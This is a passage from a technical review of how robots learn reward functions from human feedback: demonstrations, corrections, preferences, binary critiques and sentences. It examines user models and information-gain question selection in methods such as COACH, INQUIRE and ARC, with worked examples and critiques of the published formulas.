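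Jeon and colleagues model a correction as the person pushing the robot's arm at one moment. The grounding bends the rest of the trajectory smoothly to pass through the new point while keeping both ends fixed. In their example, a robot has to reach a goal on a grid with a rug in the way. A demonstration provides information about both the rug and the goal, but a correction provides information only about the rug, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

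Ratings fit the choice formula less well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), an option is a trajectory together with a number from a fixed range, and the grounding maps every rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory. The formula alone would therefore make all ratings equally probable, so the robot needs a separate rule to link the numbers to rewards. Critiques have the same problem because they are ratings on a two-point scale.

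Preferences take much less physical effort to give than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while twelve others who guided the robot by hand rated it at 31.7 (p = 0.002). A critique should take no more physical effort than a preference, and the person has one fewer trajectory to watch.

### What "good" can mean

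Jeon and colleagues model a critique as a comparison between the trajectory shown, ξ, and the one the person expected:

P("good" | R) = exp(β R(ξ)) / (exp(β R(ξ)) + exp(β R(ξ_expected))).

The robot can't observe what the person expected, so it has to make an assumption. Researchers have interpreted "good" in three main ways, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) helps to distinguish.

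"Good" could mean high reward by some fixed standard. TAMER, an algorithm by Knox and Stone, treats each piece of feedback as an example of the reward for the latest state and action. It learns to predict this reward and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up rewards over time, which avoids the known problem that a robot trying to collect as much praise as possible might step back and forth in front of the table to be praised repeatedly for approaching it.

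"Good" can also mean optimal. Two other algorithms, SABL and Policy Shaping, treat praise as noisy evidence about the policy the person wants to teach. The formula by Jeon and colleagues would not suit this reading, because if the person expected the best possible trajectory, even a perfect one would only match that expectation and get praise half the time.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a third reading, that "good" means better than what the learner usually does. They express this with the advantage function,

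A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from the start. Their algorithm, COACH, treats the person's feedback as an estimate of this difference.

Suppose a robot used to drop the vase but now puts it at the edge of the table, and the person says "good". Dropping the vase is worth 0 to this person, the edge is worth 5 and the centre is worth 10. The table shows which verdict on the edge each reading predicts, depending on the robot's habit:

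| Reading of "good" | Usually drops the vase | Usually uses the edge | Usually uses the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above a fixed standard of 7 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Optimal action | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Better than the current policy | Good (+5) | Neutral (0) | Bad (−5) |

Only the third reading predicts the praise, so a robot that uses either of the others can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally probable, the true one and one that swaps the values of the edge and the centre, and assumes that the person gives the predicted verdict nine times out of ten. If it takes "good" to mean optimal, one "good" lowers the probability of the true reward function from 0.5 to 0.1. Three in a row lower it to about 0.001, so the robot becomes almost certain that the person wants the vase at the edge. If it takes "good" to mean better than before,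 the probability stays at 0.5, because either place is better than the floor.

Later, the robot usually puts the vase in the centre, but it tries the edge once more and the person says "bad". Under the optimal reading, this verdict contradicts one earlier "good" and cancels it out, so the probability of the true reward function returns to 0.5. Under the advantage reading, that probability rises to 0.9, because the person must prefer the centre to the edge.

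MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge behaviour in this way. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one of these dogs for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

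The researchers compared the ratings of the first step in the third round, which was the same for everyone. It averaged 9.8 after a bad dog, −18.3 after an alright dog and −10.8 after a good dog. The ratings after a bad dog differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both). A fixed standard, whether high reward or optimal action, cannot explain this. The advantage function doesn't fit perfectly either. It predicts a rating near zero when the dog does what it has always done, yet the participants with an alright dog gave the lowest average rating. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

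As the learner adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why trainers praise less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER unlearned a behaviour on a TurtleBot robot because it could not account for this decline. They used COACH to train five behaviours on the same robot.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the person's feedback expresses the reward, the right policy or the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

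The robot also has to work out which action the person is judging. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so COACH assigns feedback to an earlier step. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. COACH used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied COACH to neural networks, used just over one second. A verdict on a finished trajectory avoids this problem, but the robot then doesn't know which part the person liked.

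COACH changes the robot's policy directly and keeps no belief about the reward, so it can't predict answers or choose questions by information gain. A system that can do both could still interpret critiques as advantages, but its user model would need to include what the person has already seen. If the robot shows unrelated trajectories instead of its own current behaviour, the person may compare each one with the last few.

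### Choosing the kind of question

If a robot can predict every kind of answer, it can also choose which kind to ask for. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that compares the expected information gain of demonstrations, corrections, preferences and critiques (called "binary rewards" in the paper). The robot has to learn the weights of a reward function that is a weighted sum of a trajectory's features.

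INQUIRE describes each kind of question by its query space (everything the robot could ask) and its choice space (everything the person could answer). The algorithm samples random actions to approximate the set of all trajectories from the current state. In the table, T is this sample of trajectories.

| Question | What the robot presents | Choice space | Accepted trajectories | Rejected trajectories |
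|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The current state | Any trajectory in T | The one the person performs | All others in T |
| Correction | One trajectory | Any trajectory in T | The corrected one | The one shown |
| Preference | Two trajectories | Either of them | The one the person picks | The other |
| Critique, "good" | One trajectory | Good or bad | The one shown | All others in T |
| Critique, "bad" | One trajectory | Good or bad | All others in T | The one shown |

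The user model adds up exp(βR) over the accepted trajectories and divides the result by the same sum over the accepted and rejected trajectories together:

P(c | R) = Σ_accepted exp(β R(t)) / Σ_accepted and rejected exp(β R(t)).

Fitzgerald and colleagues tried different values of β and set it to 20 for all four kinds of answer. For a demonstration, the formula applies the choice rule of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to whole trajectories.

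For a critique, the formula needs an adjustment. "Good" has one accepted trajectory and "bad" has all the others, so the robot would expect to hear "bad" almost every time. When the robot chooses a question, it therefore compares the trajectory shown, q, with the average of the others:

P("good" | R) = exp(β R(q)) / (exp(β R(q)) + average of exp(β R(t)) over the others).

To choose a question, INQUIRE goes through these steps:

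1. It samples trajectories from the current state and computes exp(βR) for each one under every sampled set of weights. All four kinds of question use these numbers, which saves a great deal of computation.
2. For each kind of question, it predicts the answers to every possible query and finds the query with the highest expected information gain.
3. It divides each of these four gains by the logarithm of the cost of that kind of question, then asks the query with the highest result. If all questions cost the same, it simply asks the most informative one.
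4. It adds the answer to all earlier answers and searches for weights that make the whole collection most probable. It repeats this search from many random starting points to get a new sample of weights.

The last step only approximates a Bayesian update. Callaghan, one of INQUIRE's developers, explains in the thesis *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023) that the algorithm stops each search early to keep the sampled weights spread out. The robot's uncertainty therefore depends partly on when the search stops.

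The published formula for corrections is also questionable. It gives each possible correction the probability of beating the trajectory shown, but these probabilities don't add up to one. If 100 trajectories had equal rewards, each would get 0.5, for a total of 50. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention rescaling the probabilities only for critiques. Without rescaling, the score for a correction is not a true information gain, and the algorithm can't compare it fairly with the scores for other kinds of answer.

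Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with a simulated user in four domains. In parameter estimation, the robot had to find eight hidden weights directly, so they left out demonstrations, which would have revealed them. The linear dynamical system domain also had eight weights. The other two domains, landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza, had four weights each. In every domain except parameter estimation, they tested the robot both with a new starting state for each question and with the same starting state for all 20 questions.

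The DemPref baseline collected three demonstrations and then used volume removal to choose preference questions. The other baselines each used only one kind of question. INQUIRE performed best on average across the domains, and its lead was clearest when the starting state never changed. Repeated demonstrations are then nearly identical and add little, just as performing A again added little in the vase example.

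When every question was assumed to take the same effort to answer, INQUIRE hardly used critiques. In parameter estimation, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to preferences. In the other domains, it started with one demonstration and then asked for preferences, with an occasional further demonstration in the landing task. This order makes sense because a demonstration chosen from 1,000 trajectories can provide up to about 10 bits, while a preference or critique can provide at most 1 bit. Preferences probably did better than critiques because the robot had more possible preference questions to choose from. With 100 trajectories, it can ask for 100 different critiques or compare 4,950 different pairs.

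Fitzgerald and colleagues then set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a critique. With these costs, the robot asked for many more critiques, at the start in the linear system, midway through parameter estimation, and throughout the landing task. INQUIRE had the best average trade-off between cost and accuracy.

These results depend heavily on how the algorithm weighs cost. It divides the information an answer provides by the logarithm of the answer's cost, so it chooses a critique over a demonstration only if the critique provides at least 54% as much information, even though the critique's cost is a quarter of the demonstration's. To be chosen over a preference, a critique must provide at least 70% as much. If the algorithm divided by the cost itself, these thresholds would be 25% and 50%, and it would presumably ask for even more critiques.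 The costs are also only examples, which Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure with people.

### A teacher with a different rule

The simulated user in these tests followed a different rule from the one INQUIRE assumes. It drew its own sample of trajectories and said "good" if the one shown had a reward at or above the 75th percentile, which is a fixed standard of high reward. INQUIRE's user model is closer to the optimal reading, because at β = 20 the best trajectories dominate the average.

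Suppose there are 101 trajectories with rewards spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The simulated user always calls a trajectory with a reward of 0.8 good, but INQUIRE assigns this answer a probability of only 0.25. It rates "good" as more likely than "bad" only for rewards above about 0.85, so it predicts the wrong answer for every trajectory with a reward between 0.75 and 0.85.

The mismatch is worse when the robot updates its weights, because the published update formula leaves out the adjustment for critiques. The accepted and rejected trajectories for "good" are then the same as for a demonstration. If the simulated user approves of a trajectory that is only in the top quarter, the robot treats it as the one the user would have performed. Critiques might have been more useful with a better user model, but these tests can't show how much more.

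Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user was optimal, unlike real people, and that different kinds of answer probably need different values of β. A poor demonstration may still complete the task, but a person who gives a mistaken critique tells the robot the opposite of what they meant.

Callaghan changed both the user model and the simulated user in a follow-up. His learner assumes

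P("good" | R) = exp(β R(ξ)) / (exp(β R(ξ)) + exp(−β R(ξ))),

so it expects "good" whenever the reward is above zero. But two of the three forms of reward function that he tested can only produce positive rewards. With β = 20, even a reward of 0.1 gives "good" a probability of 0.98. A learner that expects to hear "good" about everything will see almost no value in asking.

The simulated user judged each trajectory against a standard halfway between the lowest and highest rewards it expected. After seeing each trajectory from the learner, it reset the lowest expected reward to that trajectory's reward, which moved the standard. If rewards can range from 0 to 10, the standard starts at 5, and a trajectory worth 6 is good. The standard then rises to 8, so the same trajectory is bad the next time. The participants who trained the virtual dog behaved similarly, but the learner's user model doesn't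 include a moving standard.

Critiques did badly in Callaghan's version of the pizza task, which had six features and let the learner ask 20 questions of a single kind. He scored the final result by its similarity to the simulated user's ideal. When the learner had the right form of reward function, average scores were 0.19 to 0.59 for critiques, 0.36 to 0.72 for corrections, 0.67 to 0.84 for preferences, and almost 1 for demonstrations. Callaghan concluded that critiques alone are undesirable, but the learner's faulty model of the user may explain much of the gap.

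He also ran a study in which eleven people taught the pizza and landing tasks, and the learner chose which kind of question to ask. The learner mostly chose demonstrations, corrections and preferences, so the study provides little evidence about how well a robot can learn from real people's critiques.

### Choosing among reward functions

A robot can also ask a person to judge the reward function behind a behaviour. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the person chooses from a small set of reward functions and can see the behaviour each one produces.

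In one example, Alice is designing a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until the program picks the best flight in her test set, which is nonstop and costs $7. She doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one during the test. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

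Inverse reward design, an earlier method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence of what she wants. But the final version of that function shows only which flight she likes best. In the active method, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

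In the user model, the probability that a person chooses a reward function w is proportional to exp(β × the expected true reward of the behaviour that w produces). The robot offers the person the set of reward functions with the highest expected information gain. A perfectly rational person who chooses from all the reward functions at once reveals only the best one. If the robot asks about pairs instead, it can learn the whole ranking, as it could from preferences in the vase example.

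Finding the best set of options can take a long time, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the set one option at a time, which takes around 500 evaluations. In their simulations, this method did as well as searching 10,000 random sets, and much better than asking about one random set. They also tested questions in which the person adjusts the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the others stay fixed.

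The simulations used a flight-buying task and a grid with hot and cold objects. After about five questions, choosing from small random sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than choosing once from the full set. The robot could learn a complicated reward function, with hundreds of interactions between features, by asking only about simple weighted sums. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a simple weighted sum, it became confident but behaved badly.

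The simulated user and the learner both had β = 0.5, so the learner knew exactly how reliable the answers were. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that people answer large questions as accurately as small ones, an assumption they call unrealistic. They did not test the method with people.

### Answering with a sentence

A person could say "move farther from the stove" instead of "bad". In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows one trajectory and the person types how it should change. This feedback is much less ambiguous than "good" or "bad", because the person explicitly compares the trajectory shown with a better one.

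The robot first learns to represent trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space. It trains on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes the difference between them, such as "move faster". It can then add the vector for a new sentence to the vector for the trajectory shown, and the sum represents an imaginary trajectory with the requested change. In simulation, the vectors matched the described difference for 85% of test examples with one robot and 83% with another.

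The robot draws two conclusions from each sentence. The person probably prefers the imaginary trajectory to the one shown, and probably also prefers it to the trajectories that other sentences would have produced, since they could have asked for a different change. Using both conclusions led to better results than using either alone.

In principle, a sentence can carry more information than a critique or a preference. One simulated task had 629 sentences, but they described changes in only five features. If each feature can change in two directions, there are ten different requests, so a sentence can provide at most about 3.3 bits.

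The robot again chooses which trajectory to show by maximising expected information gain. Its user model makes a sentence more probable the better the sentence's vector lines up with the direction from the trajectory shown to the optimal one, whereas the other methods use an exponential rule. As written, the model gives a negative probability to a sentence that points the wrong way, so it works only if the robot leaves out such sentences. The simulated users chose sentences by a different rule, but the robot still learned faster with active selection than with random.

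Hirota and colleagues also ran studies with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. In one, ten people each gave 20 answers in sentences and 20 preferences, both about randomly chosen trajectories. The average survey score was 23.9% higher for sentences. Participants also took 11.3% less time to give a sentence than a preference, even though they had to type, because they watched only one trajectory. Their ratings of the robot's learned behaviour were significantly better over the session (p < 0.05). However, eight of the ten found preferences convenient, while six found sentences convenient.

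Ten other people compared active selection with random selection, giving feedback in sentences both times. Active selection scored 8.31% higher in the survey, but the improvement in ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and asked 20 questions, so both methods must have shown many of the same trajectories.

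## Predicting the critique of a whole trajectory

Suppose a robot carries a vase from the cupboard to the table in eight steps. The first seven go well, but in the last it sets the vase down at the very edge of the table. A person who can give only one label to the whole run must either call the last step good or call the first seven bad. Cui and Niekum's algorithm, ARC, lets the person split the run wherever the behaviour turns from good to bad or back again, and label each segment. Here a single split after the seventh step gives the robot a label for all eight steps.

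To choose which run to show, ARC has to predict these labels for every run it considers. It predicts them one action at a time.

### What the person marks

ARC treats a segment as a list of labelled actions. If the person marks steps 1 to 7 as good and step 8 as bad, the robot stores seven state-action pairs as good examples and one as a bad example. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can learn from part of a trajectory because it treats each pair as separate evidence. Some other methods can't, because they compare the features collected over a whole trajectory.

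The problem of working out which part of a behaviour led to a judgement, called credit assignment, also arises when people give preferences. In *Active Preference Learning Using Trajectory Segmentation*, Patel (2019) uses a program to cut pairs of driving trajectories into segments according to properties such as speed, heading or curvature, and a person compares them segment by segment. In one example, two cars overtake a third. The first car is better at the start because it leaves more room when it changes lane, but the second is better in the next segment because it stays in the middle of the road. A person choosing between the complete trajectories would have to weigh these points against each other, and the algorithm would then have to work out how each one affected the choice. Patel reports faster learning with segments.

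In ARC, the person divides the trajectory into segments. The boundaries then fall where the person's opinion changes, which a rule based on speed or curvature can't guarantee, but the person has more work to do.

Cui and Niekum imagined that a robot in trouble could send a run to a remote call centre, where somebody could judge it without being able to steer the robot. But they assume that the person has instructions to call an action good if it is optimal and bad if it is not. Someone who watches the robot take a sensible route to the table must therefore know whether a better one existed. Judging a run takes less skill than steering the robot, but under these instructions it takes much of the same knowledge as answering an action query.

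### The probability of "good" and "bad"

ARC's user model gives each label a probability:

P("good" | s, a, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Z,

P("bad" | s, a, R) = 1 − exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β Q(s, b; R)) over all actions b that are possible in state s. The first line is the formula that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses for an action the person demonstrates. ARC therefore assumes that a person approves of an action exactly as often as they would choose it themselves.

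When there are two actions, "bad" has the same probability as choosing the other action, so a critique is as informative as an action query. With more actions, a "bad" label is less informative. If one of four actions is optimal, a demonstration rules out the other three, while a "bad" label rules out only the action shown. Cui and Niekum point out that most states have more bad actions than good ones, which makes a positive label more valuable than a negative one.

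The assumption fails when several actions are equally good. Suppose the robot can carry the vase around a cup on the left or on the right, both routes are optimal, and every other action is much worse. A person would go left about half the time but should call either route good every time. ARC gives "good" a probability of 0.5 for each route, so it predicts that the person will call an optimal route bad half the time. Increasing β doesn't help, because the two actions have the same Q-value. With three equally good actions, the predicted probability of "good" falls to one third. Cui and Niekum note that a state can have several optimal actions, but their formula does not account for this.

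This can make the robot ask a useless question and then draw a false conclusion from the reply. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally probable. Under the first, left and right are equally good, and under the second, only left is good. For the left route, ARC assigns the answer "good" a probability of 0.5 under the first reward function and 1 under the second, so it predicts an information gain of 0.31 bits. But a careful person would say "good" in both cases, so the answer gives the robot no information. The robot nevertheless raises the probability that only left is good from 0.5 to 0.67 when it hears "good".

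The mistake lasts until the robot has seen labels for both tied actions. It can recover by also showing the right-hand route. If the person labels that route "good" too, the robot can infer the tie, because a second "good" would be almost impossible if only left were good.

The robot could avoid this problem by dividing exp(βQ) by its value for the best available action instead of by the sum over all actions. Every optimal action would then have probability 1 of being called good, and that probability would fall as actions got worse. This would model the person as judging each action against the best one available, as their instructions require.

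### Scoring one action

ARC scores an action by how much the person's label is expected to change the robot's belief about the reward. The vase example from the start of this report illustrates the calculation. With β = 2 and the same two equally probable reward functions, the robot considers showing the person the action "carry it to the centre".

1. The robot samples reward functions from its current belief. With only two candidates, it can simply list them.
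2. It imagines that the person says "good" and updates the belief. The probability that they want the centre rises from 0.5 to 0.66, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.07 bits.
3. It imagines that the person says "bad" and updates the original belief again. The probability falls to 0.21, a divergence of 0.27 bits.
4. It predicts each label by averaging the user model over the current belief. "Good" has a probability of 0.65 and "bad" has a probability of 0.35.
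5. It multiplies each divergence by the probability of its label and adds the results. This gives 0.14 bits, the same as asking the person to choose between the two actions.

The fourth step keeps the robot from choosing a question because of an answer the person is unlikely to give. Cui and Niekum give the example of an action to which the robot assigns a 0.99 probability of being good. Hearing "bad" would change that probability a great deal, but the person is very unlikely to say it.

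In a real task, steps 2 and 3 take a lot of computation because the robot has to run the random walk of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning once for each imagined label, solving a planning problem at every step of the walk. It keeps only every 20th reward function from the walk because neighbouring ones are too similar to count as separate samples.

The robot then has to estimate a divergence from two sets of samples. In the paper's text, it does this by measuring the distance from each new-belief sample to the kth nearest of the other new samples and to the kth nearest of the old ones. If the old samples are much further away, the new belief has concentrated in a region that the old belief hardly covered, and the divergence is large.

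The text and the pseudocode (Algorithm 2) differ on step 4. The text correctly describes the robot predicting the label from its current belief, but in the pseudocode the robot predicts each label from a belief it has already updated on that label.

Weighting each answer by its probability under the updated belief could undo the protection against unlikely answers. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of a reward function under which the person will certainly say "good", and under the only other candidate the person will certainly say "bad". Hearing "bad" would move the belief by 6.64 bits, but this has a 1% chance of happening, so the question scores only 0.08 bits across both answers. After updating on "bad", however, the robot considers "bad" certain. If it used that probability as the weight, the question would score almost 6.7 bits.

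Algorithm 2 avoids this extreme case because it rescales the updated beliefs only after computing the weights. The weights are still wrong because the probability of a label is counted twice, in the update and in the prediction. The effect is proportionally larger for questions with unreliable answers. In the earlier example with four trajectories, the person calls X good with probability 0.9 under one reward function and 0.1 under the other. X's score falls from 0.53 to 0.44 bits, even if the starting probabilities add up to one. For W, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and the score falls by almost half, from 0.15 to 0.08 bits. Cui and Niekum do not discuss the difference between the two versions, so it is unclear which one produced their results.

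### From one action to a trajectory

A robot with four actions can produce 65,536 eight-action sequences from a single starting point, too many to score. It could build a sequence greedily by adding the most informative action at each step, but the result might wander back and forth, making it hard for a person to judge.

ARC instead samples reward functions from its belief, computes the best policy for each one, and follows these policies to produce candidate trajectories. Each candidate therefore reflects a single goal. A person who watches the robot take a long way round the cups can see that it is avoiding the cups, whether or not they want it to.

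ARC can only show the person behaviour that is optimal under some reward function the robot considers plausible, so it can't put together a run that deliberately tests two unrelated doubts. That behaviour can still be bad, because a policy that is optimal under a wrong reward function may be terrible under the right one.

ARC can't score a candidate trajectory by adding up separate scores for its actions. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and all eight actions in a trajectory are good under one and bad under the other. If the person's labels are reliable, each action alone has a score of 1 bit. The sum would be 8 bits, even though the first label identifies the correct reward function and the other seven add no information.

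ARC avoids this double counting by scoring the actions in order:

1. It scores the first action as described above.
2. It finds the expected label for that action, which is the more probable one, and adds it provisionally to the evidence.
3. It scores the second action with this label in place, adds that action's expected label, and continues to the end of the trajectory.
4. It adds up the scores with a discount:

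G(trajectory) = Σ_i λ^i G(s_i, a_i), where λ = 0.9.

If the first action has index 0, it counts in full and the eighth counts for 0.48. Cui and Niekum discount later actions because their scores depend on more assumed labels. If each assumed label had an independent 90% chance of being right, 0.48 would be the chance that all seven labels before the eighth action were right. But ARC uses the same discount however probable the earlier labels are, even though it has computed those probabilities.

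After scoring all the candidates, ARC shows the person the one with the highest total. The person's actual labels then replace the provisional ones.

The eight labels have 256 possible combinations, and ARC follows only one of them. To compute the exact information gain from this sequence of scores, the robot would have to score the second action once for each possible label of the first, the third action once for each of the four possible pairs of earlier labels, and so on, for a total of 255 scores instead of eight. Each score requires two random walks, so following one combination reduces the work for one trajectory from 510 walks to 16.

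The shortcut can badly misjudge a trajectory when an unlikely label would open up new questions. Suppose the robot considers three reward functions, and the person always labels two actions as follows:

| Reward function | Probability | Label for action 1 | Label for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the vase in the centre | 0.6 | Good | Good |
| Wants the vase near the window | 0.2 | Bad | Good |
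| Wants the vase left in the cupboard | 0.2 | Bad | Bad |

Together, the two labels always identify the right reward function, so the exact information gain is the entropy of the belief, 1.37 bits. If action 1 comes first, it scores 0.97 bits. Its expected label is "good", which leaves only the first reward function, so ARC gives action 2 a score of zero, for a total of 0.97 bits. This total leaves out the 40% chance that the person calls action 1 bad, in which case the label for action 2 would provide one bit.

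If the two actions came in the opposite order, action 2 would score 0.72 bits. Its expected label, "good", would leave two reward functions with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so action 1 would score 0.81 bits, or 0.73 after the discount. The total would be 1.45 bits. ARC would therefore score one order much higher than the other, although the person's labels give the same information in either order.

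Errors like these matter most early, when the robot has little information about which labels to expect. As it learns more, the expected labels are right more often. Cui and Niekum say the same about their estimates, and they predicted that ARC would start slowly and then catch up with the method they compared it to.

### An example with single actions

Before testing whole trajectories, Cui and Niekum illustrated the score for single actions on a 5 by 5 grid. Every cell had one of five features, and the robot started with two demonstrations. It then asked about the action with the highest score in each of four rounds:

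| Round | Score of the chosen action | Entropy of the belief | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.26 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 4.96 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 5.29 | 150.42 | 0% |

The chosen actions tended to explore cells with features the robot knew little about, and by the fourth round its policy was optimal.

But the scores can't be true information gains. A label with two possible values can provide at most 1 bit on average, and the chosen actions scored more than 4 bits. One possible cause is the distance method, which multiplies its average by the number of values in the reward function. If the robot learns a separate reward for each of the 25 cells, as the printed algorithm does, a 10% error in the typical ratio of distances shifts the estimate by about 2.4 nats, or 3.4 bits. The wrongly scaled weights in Algorithm 2 could also distort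 the scores.

An inflated score can still rank actions correctly if the error is similar for all of them. But the robot can't use it to decide when to stop, because it can't sensibly weigh a score of 4.28 against a minute of the person's time. The scores also rose over the four rounds, while the drop in entropy shrank from 72 to 8 to 1. This is only one run, and a single answer can reduce entropy by more or less than expected, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't test how well the scores predict learning.

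In the last round, the entropy hardly changed, but the policy loss fell from 24% to zero. The robot's remaining uncertainty about the reward no longer affected what it should do.

### Tests with trajectories

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot moved up, down, left or right on an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell had a random combination of 8, 16, 32 or 48 features, and its reward was a sum of those features with random weights. They ran 100 experiments for each number of features.

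In the second task, the robot had to place an object on a table relative to two objects already there. It could move its gripper one step in any of eight directions or keep it still. The 32 features described positions such as "one step to the left of object A". The experiments used four true reward functions, one of which made several actions equally good in some states, and each function was tested in 100 experiments.

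Cui and Niekum compared ARC with two other methods. With Random, the person saw a randomly chosen trajectory. With active sampling, a method from Lopes and colleagues, the person demonstrated the right action in separate states where the robot was most unsure of it. Cui and Niekum set the number of these states per round to the number of steps in ARC's trajectories, so that both methods received the same number of examples.

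Counting only rounds favours active sampling in this comparison, because the robot learns more from the right action than from a label for an action that may be wrong. After four rounds on the grid, ARC's policy loss was roughly halfway between active sampling's and Random's. After 12 rounds, it was close to active sampling's, and lower on the grids with fewer features. With 48 features and trajectories of eight steps, ARC beat Random by a large margin but caught up with active sampling only slowly.

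ARC did better on the table task, where it had lower policy loss and entropy than both other methods after five rounds. Cui and Niekum attribute this mainly to the task's small size, since a few labels are enough to make the robot's predictions roughly accurate. Ties in the reward function also hurt active sampling, which learns of only one right action per state, and the entropy of its belief rose after seven rounds. ARC can collect "good" labels for all the tied actions, which corrects its user model's error about each one alone.

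The questions in the table task also looked sensible. ARC started with no demonstrations, so its first question was random. Its second and third questions were mostly about the area around the highest-reward positions, where the robot could quickly learn which features mattered most.

It is less clear how much of ARC's lead over Random came from predicting critiques. ARC chose from trajectories that were each optimal for some plausible reward function, and if Random did not, part of the lead may come from ARC's better candidates. In a later test, Brown and colleagues also used 8 by 8 grids with 48 features and trajectories of eight steps, but their random method started in a random state and then followed the robot's current best policy. ARC still had a clearly lower policy loss for the same number of questions, though it took far longer to choose each one. This suggests that the choice of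 trajectory matters, at least when the critic gives perfect labels.

### Counting the person's effort

ARC's main claimed advantage is that it saves effort. On the grid, the simulated critic needed an average of two cuts per eight-step trajectory. Cui and Niekum counted each cut, label or demonstration as one unit of effort, and repeating an earlier label or demonstration as a tenth of a unit. By this measure, ARC reduced policy loss faster than both other methods.

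The result depends on how much effort each kind of feedback is assumed to take. In each round, active sampling asked for eight demonstrations, while ARC needed about two cuts. If placing a cut took four times as much effort as naming the right action, a round would be equally demanding with either method, even without counting the labels for the segments. A cut could well take that much effort, because the person has to watch the whole run and judge all eight actions before placing the cuts. Cui and Niekum did not count the effort of watching or measure how long any of these tasks takes a person.

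However, two cuts may be more than a person would normally need. Features were scattered at random over the grid, so good and bad actions could alternate quickly. Cui and Niekum expected tasks with more structure to produce longer segments. If a trajectory would still be split into many short segments, ARC could subtract a penalty from its score each time an action's expected label differed from the previous one.

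### Wrong labels

In most of the tests, the simulated critic never made a mistake, so Cui and Niekum set β to 200. At this value, the robot treats even a small difference in Q-value as decisive. If one of two actions has a Q-value 0.1 lower than the other, the modeled chance that the person approves of it is about 2 in a billion.

They then tested ARC with 10%, 20% and 40% noise in the labels, using grids with 16 features and a β of 100. Noise hurt the robot's performance. They also compared β values of 10, 20, 50 and 100, and found that lowering β could improve performance with 40% noise.

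Some of the damage would affect any algorithm. If a fixed share of labels is wrong at random, there is a limit to how much a single label can tell even an ideal learner that knows the error rate:

| Share of wrong labels | Maximum information per label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 40% | 0.03 bits |

At 40%, eight labels together provide less than a quarter of a bit, so slow learning under these conditions says little about ARC itself.

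Lowering β only partly solves the problem, because ARC's model assumes that people make mistakes mainly when two actions are almost equally good, whereas random errors are just as common when one action is clearly better. Suppose β is 100 and two reward functions disagree about which of two actions is better. If each favors its preferred action by 0.1, one label changes the odds between the reward functions by a factor of about 22,000. If each favors its preferred action by 0.5, that factor is raised to the fifth power, so one wrong label in an obvious case cancels out five correct labels in close cases.

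With a β of 10, the factors are much smaller, at 2.7 and 148. The robot takes longer to become confident in a wrong answer, but the wrong label still cancels out five correct ones. A user model with a fixed error rate would put the same limit on every label's influence. At an error rate of 10%, for example, no label could change the odds by more than a factor of nine.

Lowering β also reduces the probability that ARC assigns to a good action being called good. If the best of four actions is better than each of the others by 0.1, a β of 10 gives it only a 48% chance of being called good. At β = 0 the chance is 25%, so the model describes someone who says "bad" three times out of four, rather than someone who labels actions by tossing a coin. The robot would then draw the wrong conclusions from a critic who mistakes good actions for bad as often as bad actions for good.

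Cui and Niekum suggest setting β separately for each label, with a lower value for labels that are inconsistent with the other evidence. This would protect the robot from random errors. But it would also lower β for correct labels that contradict the robot's beliefs, and those labels are often the most informative.

### Would people label trajectories this way?

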